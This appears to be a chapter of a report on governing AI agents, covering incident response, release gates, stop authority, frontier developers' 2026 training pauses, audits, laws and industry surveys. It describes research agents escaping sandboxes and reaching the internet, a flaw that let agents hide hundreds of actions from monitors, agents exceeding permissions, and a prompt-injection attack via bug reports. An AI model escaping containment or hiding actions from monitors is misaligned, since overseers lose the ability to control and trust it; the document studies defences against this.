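Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices leave victims exposed and do too little for organisations that deploy agents. Parnes is an executive at Mitiga, a security company that sells incident response, but much of the criticism is fair because the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents. An organisation that rents a model cannot preserve the model's weights or inspect reasoning that the provider does not disclose.

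The ten practices help an outside victim even less, because they are for whoever operates the agent. Practice 8 would help a victim if the operator followed it, but it is voluntary and depends on the operator noticing the incident. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into during tests had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

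Despite the gap in the document, a victim can use ordinary incident guidance, since the steps for closing a breach are much the same whether a person or an agent caused it. The gap is more serious for deployers, who need information that their suppliers hold. The example company's contract should require the provider to report any relevant incident within, say, 72 hours and to give access to its records of the model's side of each exchange. SC Media recommends similar terms for outside testers, so that a tester who discovers a faulty set-up months later can tell each customer whether it affected their runs.

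### Intrusions by an attacker's agents

Criminals or foreign states may also use AI agents to break into a company. CISA issued guidance on this threat in December 2026. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and urged faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorisation.

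The example company has fewer options against someone else's agent. It can only cut off the accounts and connections the agent is using and isolate the systems the agent has reached. It can't pause the attacker's machine, read the agent's instructions or ask its developer for a transcript.

AI-driven attacks make a fast response more important. Help Net Security reports that in a ransomware campaign described by the security firm Sysdig, an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. An engineer who needs a director's permission to disconnect the billing service could lose half an hour. To avoid this delay, the company could list in advance which systems the on-call engineer may disconnect, on what evidence and for how long. The list should require stronger evidence for the billing service than for an internal test server, because disconnecting billing by mistake would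 lose the company some sales.

Prompt injection can combine the two kinds of incident. An attacker's agent might file hundreds of bug reports, each with a differently worded instruction, until the company's agent obeys one. Pausing the company's agent would stop the damage from that route, but the attacker could try another, so the company would also have to block the source of the reports and check its other agents.

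## Who decides, who audits and how far organisations comply

An on-call engineer can disconnect a live system in the middle of the night only if the company has already given them the authority. Someone also has to decide whether an agent is ready for production, whether the company can accept the risks that remain after testing, and when a stopped agent may restart. If the company hasn't assigned these decisions, the team with the nearest deadline will probably make them.

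### Five roles

The system owner is responsible for an agent's purpose, permissions and upkeep. The security reviewer checks whether the tests and controls support the owner's claims about the agent. The release authority decides whether the agent has met the conditions of its release gate. The risk acceptor decides whether the company will accept the remaining risk. Someone with stop authority can halt the agent without asking anyone first.

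| Role | Holder at the example company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Head of infrastructure | Her team uses the infrastructure agent and can repair it |
| Security reviewer | Maya | She knows how attackers work and did not build the agent |
| Release authority | Head of security | He has no launch date to meet |
| Risk acceptor | Chief executive | Losing the customer database could bankrupt the company |
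| Stop authority | On-call engineer and the security team | One of them is always available |

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. A mistaken pause does little harm, so the on-call engineer should need only a reasonable suspicion to stop the agent. Restarting needs the release authority's agreement, because otherwise the team waiting for the agent could switch it back on.

A smaller company may have to give one person several roles, but an agent's system owner should not also be its release authority.

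### When the team that wants the release owns the gate

Suppose the head of infrastructure has promised to have the agent working by the end of the quarter, and her own team runs the gate. The company tolerates one bad change a month reaching production, so the agent has to complete about 2,600 test runs without proposing a bad change. It proposes two. The team decides that both came from oddly worded requests no engineer would write and removes them from the results, so the agent passes.

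The team may be right about the agent. Two bad changes in 2,600 runs is a rate of 0.08%, or about seven a month in production, and reviewers who miss one in ten would let through fewer than one a month. But at 95% confidence, about two a month could be getting through, which is twice the limit. Removing the two failures from the results lowers that upper figure to one a month, which the team needed to meet the limit.

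If the head of security controls the gate, the result remains a failure. The head of infrastructure can then run more tests, reduce the agent's permissions, or ask the chief executive to accept the extra risk in writing until a fixed date. The chief executive might well agree. The agent would then go live on the same day as before, but the person accountable for the loss would have seen the higher figure.

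Security staff have the opposite bias. They get blamed for break-ins but seldom for late launches, so they can protect themselves by repeatedly asking for one more test. The company can limit this by setting the conditions for launch in advance, giving the review a deadline and letting the owner appeal to the chief executive. It should also track how many appeals the chief executive grants, because if all of them succeed, the review no longer works as a check on launches.

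### How frontier developers have used the power to stop

A frontier developer has the same conflict with far more money involved, because the company that wants a new model also decides whether to stop training it. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some training in 2026.

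| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date announced |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
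| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. A month earlier, however, OpenAI had withdrawn internal access to its long-running model. The pause gave OpenAI time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring.

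OpenAI also made a rule about who must act when its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because a researcher who wants the run to continue has to prove that it is safe. But the rule still depends on people to respond, and OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

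OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, it set teams of agents to attack the repaired environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that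 could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

These pauses, like the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, show that OpenAI will accept delays to its research and products. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before an accident, since both training pauses came after agents had got out.

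### Anthropic's pledge and its later pauses

Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not put the required protections in place. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may just take the lead. One objection is that competitors are usually close behind, so the exception could apply most of the time. A company under commercial pressure also has an obvious reason to conclude that its lead is too small.

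In mid-August Anthropic's position was that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered certain environments and not whole models, but they suggest that what counts as a pause depends partly on how it is described.

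In November Anthropic went further and postponed a training run. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company would use the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

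Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay of pretraining from November to January. Outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough, and meanwhile it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The objection also applies to a new rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

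The criticism is fair unless it implies that nothing happened. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move a date. The disclosure doesn't establish that Anthropic used the extra weeks to improve security, but an auditor with access to the company could check.

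Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. So far, developers have sometimes done this voluntarily, for periods they chose themselves.

### What an internal audit examines

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work. They report to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Security reviewers assess whether an agent is safe enough to release, and internal auditors check whether they do this properly and whether anyone acts on the results.

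*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the scope of internal audit at frontier developers into three levels. Model audits test, for example, whether a filter reliably blocks harmful answers. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date as attackers find new methods. Audits of the surrounding system test access limits, logs and incident response. Governance audits examine who may approve a release, who can override a gate, and whether the board gets accurate information.

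Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident policies but suffered a huge data breach in 2017, when attackers got in through a known flaw it had not patched. At the example company, an auditor who looked only at governance might find five well-assigned roles and miss a production password on the trial machine.

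A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Employees know the systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but the public may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. Outsiders look more independent, though they may also want to sell the company consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues consider the third arrangement the most flexible for a frontier developer. It lets the head of audit examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights, while specialists work from less sensitive records.

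High-risk areas normally get an audit every year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months, and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. A year is a long time at a frontier developer, so Gomez and colleagues also suggest continuous automated checks and, after an incident, unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks. More frequent full audits would take time from the engineers who fix the problems.

The auditor's access determines how much the audit can establish. Organisation charts and policies show how the company means to work, while procedures and system documents show whether its controls are sensibly designed. Interviews and incident records show what people do under pressure, and logs and test results show what the systems did. If the company withholds interviews, incident records, logs and test results, the auditor can judge whether a control looks adequate on paper but not whether it works.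 Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors state this limit in their conclusions. They also describe ways to reduce the security risk of giving auditors this access, such as supervised rooms and access that expires.

The example company is too small to employ an auditor, but it could hire one for a week each year. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the year's agent releases and finds a valid test result for each. By the same arithmetic as in the company's own evaluations, up to 5% of releases could still have bypassed the gate. The pipeline records every release, so a simple program could compare all of them with the test results every night. The auditor could then spend the week checking whether the test results can be trusted.

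### External auditors and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months with much the same access as an employee, whereas an external auditor usually examines an agreed question over a short period. In September Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

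On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can question OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use and whether OpenAI would notice.

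thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI chooses what each assessor needs to see. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

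These restrictions are less damaging because Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and to explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Readers would at least know where evidence is missing. If an assessor's contract forbade these disclosures, its report could mislead readers by appearing complete.

Embedded evaluators are better placed to find a control that is documented but does not work in practice. In the earlier METR and Redwood review, they found a way to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, which a visitor relying on the company's documents would have been unlikely to discover. By contrast, METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR could judge where the evidence was strong or limited, but it did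 not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

Embedding evaluators in a developer's team makes them less independent. After months with the team they may come to share its assumptions, and they need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. An external auditor who works to a published standard may see less but can compare companies more easily. Using both makes sense, provided that neither the developer's research managers nor the evaluators' daily contacts can end the work early, although the developer itself still can unless a law prevents it.

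### What the law requires, and of whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not require an outside audit, but the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks.

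SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deletion of one customer's database by an internal agent would fall far below that threshold, so the law does not cover most of the incidents an ordinary company worries about, even when a frontier developer causes them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large frontier developers. It requires them to publish their safety plans and to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. OpenAI took roughly four weeks to notify Services Australia, but the New York deadline applies to reports to the state and would not by itself have ensured that the victim was notified.

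The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's introductory text exempts some purely internal use of ordinary general-purpose models, but not of models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers to show compliance. Its commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets developers choose who does the checking, so an internal audit team could do it.

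The White House accord of September 2026 calls for more auditing than SB 53 but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to thezvi, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling the accord. That suggests the accord has had some effect, although OpenAI may only be using it to describe a promise Altman had already made. A signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though it would break its word and probably get some bad publicity.

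Amodei wants Congress to make much of this compulsory. Ortutay reports that his proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, evaluators inside the companies, and a block on training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. Tech Trenches adds that every frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Binding rules would remove Anthropic's main reason for its exception, because competitors, at least those under the same law, would have to stop too.

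None of these duties applies to the example company, which trains no models. Data protection law and its contracts with customers still apply if an agent leaks customer records. But the company must decide for itself who may release an agent, what tests the agent must pass, who can stop it and whether anyone independent checks. Most adopting organisations are in this position. Any pressure to do these things well comes from customers, insurers and past accidents.

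### How far organisations comply

The evidence on what organisations do in practice comes mainly from surveys of security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association of companies and practitioners, ran several of these surveys, each for a company that sells products for controlling agents.

| Sponsor | Respondents | When | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit | 228 | January 2026 | 9% had no clear owner for agents' identity and access |
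| Strata Identity | More than 285 | September and October 2025 | 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents |
| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year |

The Aembit survey gives the most direct evidence on roles. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that security teams mainly decided how agents get access in 28% of organisations, development or engineering teams in 21%, and IT in 19%. In about a fifth of organisations, then, developers and engineers, who are the people most likely to want an agent, also controlled its access. When an agent does something unintended, 28% would hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% did not know.

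The same survey shows that organisations often skip basic controls. A third of respondents were unsure how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. Some 43% used shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a person's identity (respondents could choose several answers). For sensitive actions, 53% required human approval or review.

The other surveys suggest similar gaps. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Strata Identity, which commissioned the survey, gives its dates and reports the sample size in *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026). In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had agents in their systems that they had not known about (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), so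 they could not have given every agent an owner. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes the sample. About 53% of organisations in that survey let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but reviewed riskier ones, while 13% ran them fully autonomously (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

### What the answers of security staff can show

The sponsors profit from alarming results, and Aembit helped write its questionnaire. Baron discloses Aembit's role and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. People who answered an online survey may differ from security staff in general. Even with a random sample, a result based on 228 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, too wide to establish that more organisations give control to developers than to IT.

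According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. That figure is based on the finding that 32% could do so "very clearly", so the 68% may include many that could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them.

Some answers in Baron's survey also conflict, since 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents but only 15% said it had none in production. If respondents without agents also answered the question about changing credentials, they could account for more than half of those who were unsure.

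Incident rates are even less certain. A survey for another vendor, Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, in the Zenity survey, agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The two incident rates may differ because the surveys reached different people or because respondents had different events in mind. Security staff can count only the incidents they notice, so an organisation with poor monitoring may report fewer than a careful one.

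Self-reports are better evidence of what staff believe, and Baron's results on this are worrying. In the survey, 57% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access, but 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers. Some of them may have been thinking of other companies' agents when they agreed with the second statement, but others were probably confident in arrangements that they knew gave agents too much access.

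Likewise, 64% were at least moderately confident that they could quickly cut off an agent that misbehaved. The head of security at the example company would probably give the same answer. He could test that confidence by asking the on-call engineer, without warning, to revoke the infrastructure agent's access, and then trying its old tokens to see whether any still work.
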